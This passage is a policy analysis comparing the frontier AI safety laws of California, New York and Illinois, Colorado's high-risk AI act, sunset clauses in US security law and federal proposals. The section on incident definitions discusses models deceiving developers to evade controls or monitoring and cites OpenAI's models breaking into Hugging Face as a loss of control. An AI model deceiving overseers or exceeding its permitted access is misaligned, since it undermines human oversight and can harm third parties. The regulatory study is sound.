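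| Training threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
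| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### How New York came to use California's wording

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. That version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered distilled models. The trade publication PYMNTS reported that IBM and Meta thought the bill would burden small developers. Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the state assembly, replied that it would apply only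 to companies spending at least $100 million on training a model.

CCIA, an association of technology companies, pointed out that New York's bill defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, while California's law set the figure at more than 50. New York's fines were also much higher, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

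Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment repealed the whole text and replaced it with one that uses California's definitions. It also dropped the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models, and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

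*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the amending bill was introduced on 6 January 2026 and signed on 27 March, 80 days later. That is slightly faster than the EU's procedure for delegated acts. A bill to cover more models would probably take longer, because New York's governor and legislators had already agreed on the substance of this one before it was introduced, and developers had good reason to welcome its lower fines.

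Dropping the cost floor improved the definition, because the floor, like SB 1047's cost test, would have exempted more models over time, but dropping distilled models made it worse. The new text counts any fine-tuning a developer applies to an earlier model, but it does not mention the training of a teacher model when a developer trains a new student model to imitate it. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. At DistilBERT's ratio of 3 per cent, a student of Grok 4 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵, less than a sixth of the threshold. A student capable enough to be dangerous might need a larger share of Grok 4's total, but it would stay under the threshold at anything up to a fifth.

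### What still differs

A company covered by all three acts has to work to the shortest deadline. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the company learning facts that make it reasonably believe a critical safety incident has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. The company will presumably write one report and send it to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office inside New York's financial regulator, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.

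New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of their ownership and contacts and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. New York requires the safety framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", and Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York's act does not.

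None of these rules forbids what another requires, so a company can comply with all three by meeting the strictest version of each. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers that programmes built for California and New York should need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois until the audits begin.

The Illinois act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer has 30 days to publish the report with any permitted redactions. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no experience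 with formal audits.

These auditors will check whether a company has met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. They do not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough or whether the model is dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports a different kind of outside check, in which outside evaluators study the models' risks. It argues that developers alone cannot fully understand those risks, and that outside evaluators would be more numerous, more varied and more independent. It adds that companies' terms of service often prohibit such research. An Illinois audit could find that a company had followed a weak framework even if nobody outside the company had tested the model.

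Illinois's legislators also changed a definition slightly when they copied it. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. The Illinois definition omits those words and covers a person who trains a frontier model with computing power that meets the specifications, which include the original training run. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's very large model seems to be outside the Californian definition, because it has used little computing power itself. Its position is less clear in Illinois. The change was probably accidental, but such changes can leave a company covered in one state and exempt in another.

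California's legislators defined "critical safety incident" in two different ways in a single act. They put the main duties in the Business and Professions Code and the protection for whistleblowers in the Labor Code, each with its own definition. In the Business and Professions Code, the theft of a model's weights (its parameters) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Labor Code definition also includes theft that causes property damage. Illinois's legislators kept both subjects in one act with one definition, as codifiers recommend.

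All three legislatures made some provision for a future federal standard. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, though New York still requires a copy of each report. In Illinois, compliance with a federal rule can replace compliance with the entire act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. A company could therefore avoid some duplicate work even if Congress left the state laws in place.

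### Who can change the definitions

California's Department of Technology reviews only three definitions each year: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It can recommend changes but not make them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. If there is a federal definition, the department should align with it as far as the act's purposes allow.

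SB 53's considerations closely follow the California report, which advised lawmakers to think about when a developer can determine its status, how easily it can measure the relevant quantity and whether others can check the measurement. These considerations favour using compute. The report also urged lawmakers to look beyond compute to capabilities, effects on society and levels of risk, but SB 53's list does not include how closely a test corresponds to the level of danger.

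Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had asked for that criterion in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an earlier draft of the report. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They support compute thresholds combined with other measures, preferably capability tests. They also wanted lawmakers to consider how easily a company could evade a test and whether the test would stay accurate over time.

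Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They expect a law that isn't updated to start covering the wrong systems soon. They give three reasons why legislators hesitate to let an agency change definitions: companies cannot plan around sudden changes, the agency might extend the law to things the legislature never meant to cover, and it may lack the expertise.

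They propose choosing a competent agency, giving it access to data and experts, and having it review the definitions on a fixed schedule. A purpose clause would limit the agency's discretion. For example, a statute could allow updates to cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. The second criterion would let the agency keep an older model covered if it was still dangerous. California adopted a fixed schedule and a list of criteria, but the department has no power to act on its own conclusions.

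New York gave its regulator more power over duties than over definitions. The new office can make rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls this broad rulemaking authority. But the section granting it does not mention the definitions, and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is in the statute, so a rule that changed the threshold would be open to challenge. The office could, with less legal risk, issue rules on how to count operations, which would matter for models close to the threshold.

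The text that the Illinois Senate passed contains no general power to make rules about frontier developers. The state's emergency management agency can only recommend updates in its yearly report. A competing bill, *SB3312*, would have assigned the state's technology department to review the definitions.

California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. New York's regulator must start reporting in 2028 and Illinois's agency by 1 January 2029. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run will use about 25 times as much compute at Illinois's deadline as at California's. Even after the reports are delivered, changing the law in any of the three states would require another bill.

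### Faults that spread by copying

A single definition is easier for companies to learn, but the three states that now use it also share its flaws, including a compute threshold that began as a stopgap in the 2023 executive order. An article from the Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that fail to serve their purpose, often because they rely on a poor proxy, and discusses compute thresholds as a possible example.

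The revenue test limits one of the threshold's faults by keeping the heaviest duties from spreading to every developer whose model crosses it. It does nothing about a dangerous model below the threshold, even if one of the richest companies built it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal that would go further and regulate large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, instead of defining which models are covered. That would avoid some arguments about distillation and counting operations, but legislators would still have to decide which companies count as large AI developers.

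The copied definition of a critical safety incident may turn out to be a more serious fault. It has four parts:

- access to, alteration of or theft of a model's weights without permission, if this causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

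The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a serious loss of control, but it would meet the third part of the definition only if somebody had been hurt. It is also unlikely to meet the second part, because the acts set such a high threshold for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's duty to report would then depend on whether its models had deceived the company in the way the fourth part describes. The result would be the same under New York's and Illinois's definitions.

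This is a problem for a law meant to produce evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Department of Technology's yearly review may not help, because "critical safety incident" is not one of the three definitions it has to examine.

The three acts also share a gap in enforcement. They require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their main civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue could train a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and fail to report an incident without risking those fines. A company that can afford that much computation is not small in the ordinary sense, though legislators may have limited the penalties to spare small companies.

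Any state can correct these faults in its own act, but it would lose some of the benefit of a common text. In New York, companies and the governor have already pressed for the law to match those of other states. No one can amend all three acts at once, and no body like the Uniform Commercial Code's editorial board exists to propose the same correction to each legislature. Piecemeal legislation can therefore make a legal category hard to change too. New York shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois added audits, but neither state kept a different definition of a frontier model.

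### Colorado's act on high-risk AI

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was broader. It addressed discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and similar matters. It did not cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so it is better evidence about broad AI laws than about definitions of frontier models.

The act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about someone or were a "substantial factor" in making one. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Those businesses generally also had to assess the systems' effects and tell people that AI was involved.

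Several of these concepts were contested from the start. An AI output was a "substantial factor" if it assisted a decision and could alter the outcome. It was unclear, for example, whether software-generated summaries of job applications qualified if a manager read them before choosing whom to interview. South Korean companies have had similar trouble determining whether a system that advises a human is "high-impact".

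People also disagreed about what counted as discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, objecting that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. Supporters could reply that an applicant loses the job either way, and that companies rarely intend their software to be biased. The duty of reasonable care was a general clause, and businesses had no court decisions clarifying what it required.

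Responsibility was also hard to assign. According to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*, Colorado's definition of a developer included anyone who intentionally and substantially modified a system. A company that adapted hiring software it had bought could therefore take on a developer's duties, especially if its changes created a new risk of discrimination.

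The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators could not agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, so in a special session that August they postponed the effective date to 30 June 2026. In 2026 they replaced the act with a statute on automated decision-making technology. The Center for Data Innovation groups the new statute with other rules on how people use AI, and recommends keeping such rules separate from frontier law, with cross-references where useful.

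Colorado's terms caused trouble because they were unclear, not because new technology had made them obsolete. "Substantial factor" does not refer to any technique and could have remained in use for decades, but too many businesses could not tell whether it applied to them. The frontier acts avoid most of this uncertainty by using a numerical threshold, although that number will go out of date. They also had fewer opponents because they apply to a few wealthy companies and largely require what those companies had already promised. If Colorado had put frontier duties in the same act, the dispute over hiring and lending might have delayed those duties as well.

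### Duplicated cost or useful experiment

Lawyers disagree about whether the frontier acts form a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say the Illinois act adds to one. Pozza, Scott and White call New York's version "another unique state standard", even after the amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), sees a common model emerging, and Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), considers the three acts essentially a national framework. Illinois legislators hoped for such a framework. They estimated that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois.

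So far, complying with several state laws instead of one seems to add little cost. A company has to track three sets of deadlines and file with several offices, but it can use the same framework, risk assessments and incident report in every state. The audits will add a real expense in 2028, but a single national law that required audits would add just as much. The cost of differing state laws is easier to see in the rules on hiring software. Frontier AI law could become similarly costly if more states pass their own acts and change the definitions.

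The argument for separate laws is that states can try different rules and others can learn from the results. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with European and voluntary rules and finds evidence of this. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement. Legislators in California and New York considered mandatory outside checks and then removed them, before Illinois enacted its audits.

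The states' experience shows which proposals can pass, but not which ones make AI safer. Legislators dropped the shutdown requirement because companies and others opposed it, and no state has tried it. The effects of the three enacted laws are also hard to compare, because the same few companies must obey all of them. If Illinois's audits lead a company to improve its safety practices, it will probably do so everywhere, so there will be no unaudited company in California to compare it with. States can still learn from the audits how much they cost, whether enough qualified auditors exist and what kinds of violations they find.

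The state acts are already influencing national proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the three state laws into federal law and then displace the state versions. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Congress would copy the definition before any state had completed its first official review of it.

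Better evidence should be available soon, because California's Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting anonymised information about critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027. But its reports need not include cases where a model escaped its developer's control without injuring anyone, even though legislators could learn from those cases before somebody is hurt.

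## Laws that expire: sunset clauses in US security law

A sunset clause goes further than a yearly review like California's, which does not oblige anyone to change a definition. Under a sunset clause, the law ends on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress has put end dates on several security laws since 2001, and three of them have lapsed. One was a programme to keep terrorists from using chemicals stored at industrial plants. It is the closest of the three to frontier AI law, because it dealt with attacks that would be rare but could cause mass casualties.

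### Who has to act

The simplest sunset clause ends a law on a set date, with no plan to renew it. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, considers this suitable for emergencies such as pandemics, because people may accept stronger powers if they know when those powers will end. More often, legislators expect to vote on an extension. The law may then require an evaluation before the vote and specify the evaluation criteria and the majority needed to extend the law.

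An end date can also apply to a single provision. A funding act that President Trump signed on 2 September 2026 extended the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge fees under the federal chemicals law, according to Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If that power had lapsed, companies would still have had to obey the rest of the law.

All of these forms shift the burden of action from a statute's opponents to its supporters. To repeal an ordinary federal statute, opponents normally need the House, the Senate and the president to agree. If the statute has an end date, supporters need the same agreement to keep it, and opponents can end it by blocking renewal at any one stage.

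A legislature or president can make renewal easier by leaving it to an agency. An executive order of April 2025 required energy regulators to add conditional end dates to their rules, and lets them extend those dates by up to five years at a time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission set an end date of 5 December 2026 for a variety of its rules, then partly rescinded this. It sent the White House another rule on the subject in November, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (2026).

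A review clause leaves the burden on those who want change. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies had revised, clarified or removed text in 90 per cent of cases. The outcome evidently depends heavily on whether the reviewers want to change anything. These agencies could also rewrite their own regulations, which California's reviewers cannot do.

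### The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards

The Department of Homeland Security started this programme in 2007. Companies had to report certain dangerous chemicals if they held more than a set quantity, and officials then decided which sites were high-risk. By 2023 they had classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026). The set quantities worked much like a compute threshold used as a first filter.

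Each high-risk site needed a security plan that met 18 performance standards, on matters such as fencing, access and cybersecurity. Companies could choose the measures, but the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to approve the plan. Its inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. From 2015 the agency also checked employees and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot consult themselves.

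Congress had extended the programme four times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Major chemical companies and their trade associations wanted a five-year extension.

With a day left, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Paul argued that companies and their insurers already had good reasons to protect chemical plants, and that compliance costs kept small firms out of the market. He also complained that the Homeland Security Committee had held no hearings on whether the programme worked.

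Paul nevertheless offered to let the programme continue if the Senate attached his bill requiring officials to check every new proposal for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused because several committees had concerns about the bill. The Senate then left for recess without renewing the programme.

Paul's complaint about overlap had some basis. In 2021, GAO had compared the standards with eight federal chemical security programmes and found some duplicative requirements in six of them. It also found possible gaps, because the law exempted certain facilities. Legislators could have used the deadline to fix both problems. Instead, the programme lapsed in a dispute over an unrelated bill, even though the House, the regulated companies and most of the relevant officials supported it.

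### What stopped after July 2023

When the law expired, companies no longer had to report their chemicals, follow their security plans or admit inspectors, and the agency closed its vetting portal. Murray (2023), who was in charge of the agency's chemical security work, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that before the law expired, inspectors visited 160 sites a month and found security gaps at more than a third of them. The agency had also been vetting 9,000 names a month, so in the first four months without the law, companies made decisions about access for about 36,000 people without that check. In the same period, at least 200 more facilities probably acquired dangerous chemicals without having to report them.

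Murray thought the agency would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist during those months. The department later reported that 13 of the roughly 500,000 people it had vetted were on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. At that rate, 36,000 names would produce about one match. Vetting at the same pace until September 2026 would have covered about 330,000 more names and produced eight or nine matches.

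Being on the watchlist doesn't prove someone was planning an attack, and Murray was arguing for her own programme. But the vetting cost only about $500,000 a year, which seems cheap if it had even a small chance of preventing a disaster.

None of these figures measures how much the risk increased. By June 2026 the agency had not assessed the effects of the lapse, and GAO could not use the old inspection data because the agency no longer kept them in a reliable form. The lapse had also stopped new data from coming in. California could lose data in a similar way if its frontier AI law expired, because developers would no longer have to report incidents to the state. Legislators deciding whether to revive the law would then have less evidence about recent incidents than they had when it was in force.

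Congress had not restored the programme by September 2026, and staff losses were making it harder to restore. Congress could reinstate the duties with a single vote, but replacing inspectors who knew the plants would take much longer. The number of active staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025. Wider staff cuts were partly responsible, but a budget document quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2026) gave the sunset as one reason for cutting inspectors and eliminating the remaining voluntary programme.

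GAO recommended that the agency at least offer voluntary vetting. The department disagreed, pointing out that the legal framework for the old programme no longer existed.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

This act protects companies from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or one another. It does not require them to share anything. Congress enacted it for ten years, and its history since then has been turbulent.

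| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, in the bill that ended a government shutdown |
| 30 January 2026 | It lapsed again |
| 3 February 2026 | A funding act extended it until 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | A stopgap funding act extended it until 11 December 2026 |

These dates come from Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* and *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026), and from DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

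During the first lapse, officials and industry experts worried that the government was receiving less information about threats, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2025). A year later Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty might have discouraged new participants (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

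The February extension was retroactive to the first lapse, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Congress can restore legal protection retroactively because a court can apply it to something a company has already done, but no one can carry out an inspection retroactively. A short lapse is therefore less damaging to a law that grants protection than to one that imposes safety duties.

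The end date also gave Congress an opportunity to update the act's definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that they do not specifically mention AI or explicitly cover industrial control systems and home routers, which attackers now target. Daniel thinks the existing wording could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but wants definitions that cover matters such as distillation attacks, which copy another company's model. Congress has extended the act three times since it first lapsed, but has not updated the definitions.

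Most legislators seem to favour a long renewal. Paul, who now chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, will support one only with an amendment restricting the government's contacts with social media companies. Peters accuses him of confusing the act with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill contains one, but the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

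The same senator caused both disputes, so the two cases may make renewal look riskier than it usually is. But he could not have stopped either law so easily if it had been permanent.

### Section 215 of the Patriot Act

The Patriot Act of October 2001 expanded government surveillance after the attacks of 11 September. Section 215 allowed the FBI to obtain a secret court order for business records and other "tangible things" in terrorism and intelligence investigations. It was one of sixteen surveillance provisions that Congress set to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent and gave the other two, including section 215, a new end date.

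Congress extended section 215 nine times but made substantial changes only in 2006 and 2015. The other seven extensions just postponed its expiry. Three of those seven, in 2010 and 2011, came while the National Security Agency was using the section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, without the knowledge of the public or many members of Congress.

Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed the collection in June 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that section 215 did not authorise it. The judges refused to treat the earlier renewals as approval, because Congress could not have approved a programme that many of its members had never heard of. The section lapsed at the start of June, and within two days Congress passed a new version that ended the bulk collection.

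Of the three laws, this is the best case for a sunset. Supporters of surveillance needed a new statute, so they had a strong reason to accept limits. But the deadline achieved little until legislators and the public learned what the government was doing.

Section 215 lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate each passed a bill to renew it that spring, but the texts differed, President Trump threatened a veto, and the House abandoned its final vote, leaving the section expired. Investigators could still use it in cases that had begun before the lapse. For new cases, they had to rely on an older, narrower power that covered a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies.

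### Do end dates help legislators learn?

The main academic case for temporary laws is that legislators can act on a new risk before they understand it well, then decide again with more experience. Gersen (2007) set out this argument in *Temporary Legislation* and observed that such laws have a long history and make up a significant part of Congress's work. The argument fits frontier AI well, because legislators are in much the position that Collingridge described.

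The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, who wrote a book on the subject in 2014, distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental rules. An experimental rule also has an end date, but it applies only to some people or places, so that legislators can compare them with the rest. She argues that both kinds of rule can be compatible with legal certainty if legislators set the conditions and the evaluation in advance. Comparing people or places in this way would be difficult for frontier AI, since the same few companies operate everywhere.

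Legislators may have other reasons for choosing an end date. The book that contains *Short-to medium-term residual effects* (2013) argues that temporary laws meet less opposition, encourage lobby groups to reveal information and leave some of the political burden to later legislatures. Less opposition can help when a permanent safety law could not pass. But Frazier warns that legislators may win over opponents by promising a faithful review that never takes place.

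Kysar (2011) doubts that sunsets usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Lawmakers are unlikely to know which laws should expire or how long they should last, and supporters of temporary laws understate the costs.

The three American laws mostly support Kysar. Before the chemical programme lapsed, Paul complained that the responsible committee had held no hearings, although the deadline was meant to prompt that kind of examination. Congress extended section 215 and the information-sharing act a total of twelve times, and ten of those extensions mainly changed the dates. Three laws from one legislature are a small sample, but a legislature that is short of time can extend an expiring law just by changing the date.

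### The odds of repeated renewal

Even a popular law runs a considerable risk of lapsing if legislators have to renew it often. If each vote has a 90 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, the law's chance of surviving three renewals is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The next table applies the same calculation to a ten-year period, including a renewal at the end.

| Length of each term | Renewals in ten years | No lapse, if each has a 90% chance | No lapse, if each has a 97% chance |
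|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 2 | 81% | 94% |
| Two years | 5 | 59% | 86% |
| One year | 10 | 35% | 74% |

Actual renewals are not independent, because strong support may carry a law through each time, or one determined opponent may keep blocking it. Some lapses last only a few days. But the calculation shows why frequent renewals are a poor way to keep a safety law current.

Longer terms reduce this risk but leave definitions out of date for longer. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would use more than 3,000 times as much compute by the end of a five-year term. A single end date therefore cannot suit both the duties, which need a long term, and the threshold, which needs early correction.

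### Proposals to put end dates on AI laws

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) propose that any AI statute expire unless legislators have evidence that it works. They use compute thresholds as an example of a rule that will soon cover many more models than its drafters intended. They argue that a sunset clause would make legislators test whether duties such as audits and documentation reduce risk.

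They also recommend "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until conditions such as adequate staff or agreed standards are in place. The European Commission first proposed a similar delay for the AI Act's high-risk rules. But they would most prefer that courts apply existing law, and they warn against "a sprawling federal code drafted in 2025" for models that nobody can yet imagine.

Frazier's *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (2025) proposes that states run their AI laws as experiments, with measurable goals, data collection and built-in end dates. Congress could make federal money or technical help conditional on these features.

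Dickinson and Frazier write that a sunset "flips the burden of proof". It shifts the burden of action to a law's supporters, but it doesn't require opponents to prove anything. Paul did not have to show that the chemical programme was ineffective, and it lapsed despite the evidence its officials offered. A law can require an independent evaluation before the vote, but it cannot make later legislators read the evaluation or hold the vote in time.

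The main objection is that expiry favours whoever gains from inaction, which for safety duties means the developers who would rather not have them. They would only need to delay a bill or find one well-placed ally, without persuading a majority that the duties were useless. The public would gain most from renewal, but each person's share of the benefit is small and nobody knows who the victims of a future accident would be. Some large developers might support renewal, as the chemical companies did in 2023, but those companies' support was not enough.

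Who benefits when Congress fails to renew a law depends on what the law does. Frazier's model act would displace state laws on AI development for three years unless Congress extended it, so inaction would help the states that want to regulate. With a sunrise clause, inaction can prevent a law from taking effect. If a safety law cannot start until an agency has enough staff, its opponents can delay it indefinitely by refusing to fund the agency.

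### Letting only the definition expire

Legislators could instead put an end date on the definition of a frontier model and make the duties permanent. Developers would still have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but the legislature would have to reconsider which developers those duties covered. If it failed to renew the definition, only the law's coverage would be in doubt.

Putting an end date on a definition works only if the statute specifies what applies after that date. If nothing replaces the definition, no model is covered and the permanent duties have no effect. If the old definition continues, the end date is no stronger than a review clause. The 2023 executive order had this weakness, because its stopgap threshold had no fixed end date and was still in use when President Trump revoked the order.

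A stricter fallback would give developers a reason to help update the definition. Suppose a statute set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations for two years, after which it would drop to 10²⁵ unless legislators agreed on something else. If training became three times as efficient each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, so the lower threshold would still just cover it. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain, it would take only 10²⁴, and the fallback would be ten times too high. A lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, so the fallback is easier to defend if crossing it leads only to notification and some tests.

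Inaction would still be a problem under this arrangement. People who wanted the stricter threshold could block a more accurate one, and legislators could keep postponing the date, as Congress did with section 215. Developers might oppose the whole bill because of the fallback. But if negotiations failed, companies would still have to report dangerous incidents, and the regulator would still have a reason to keep the staff who understood those incidents.

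## Proposals for one US federal law

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have set national duties for frontier developers and barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. By December several rival proposals were in circulation, and none had become law. They differ most in who may change the definition of a frontier model and in what states could still do if that definition turned out to be wrong.

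### The Great American AI Act draft

The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Besides frontier safety, it covered job losses, free speech and international standards. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that it would also have renewed the 2015 act on sharing cyber threat information until 2035.

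Its frontier provisions largely followed the three state acts, including their threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists several differences, including that a company needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, whereas the state acts use revenue only to identify large developers. A start-up that had raised billions but sold almost nothing could therefore have trained a model above the computing threshold without having to report an incident.

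The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, would have recommended changes to the key definitions every year, starting by January 2028. As in California, only legislators could have made those changes. The Secretary of Commerce could have written rules on other matters, including minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft relied on published safety frameworks, outside audits and fines of up to $1 million a day, and would not have required companies to get government approval before releasing a model.

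The Great American AI Act would have barred states from passing, keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). General laws, such as those on product liability, and rules on how companies offer and use AI after release would have stayed in force. The ban was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025.

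However, development and use are hard to separate. A state could probably have kept a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public, but if the same law required a company to train its chatbot differently, a court might have treated it as a rule about development. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

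### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the bill within seven weeks. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that they introduced the new version, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, and that the House referred it to two committees. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is 74 pages long and covers only frontier models, so the sponsors had dropped most of their earlier draft's breadth before any committee voted on it.

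| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act as introduced, July |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Changes to the threshold | Yearly recommendations; Congress decides | A Commerce official may raise it |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Government power over release | No approval needed | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk |
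| State laws displaced | Laws specifically on model development | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| End of preemption | After three years, unless renewed | No end date |

The July bill has three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a frontier model must report incidents and publish basic facts about the model. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The spending test covers companies that invest heavily before they sell much, which the state acts miss because they use a revenue test of $500 million.

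A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the company's precautions are adequate, which Illinois's auditors do not have to consider. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Private verifiers would be the first to interpret this general clause.

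The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. Each order would have to set out the conditions for lifting it. As under a sunset clause, someone would have to act to keep the measure in force, but here it would be one official who can act in a day rather than two chambers of Congress.

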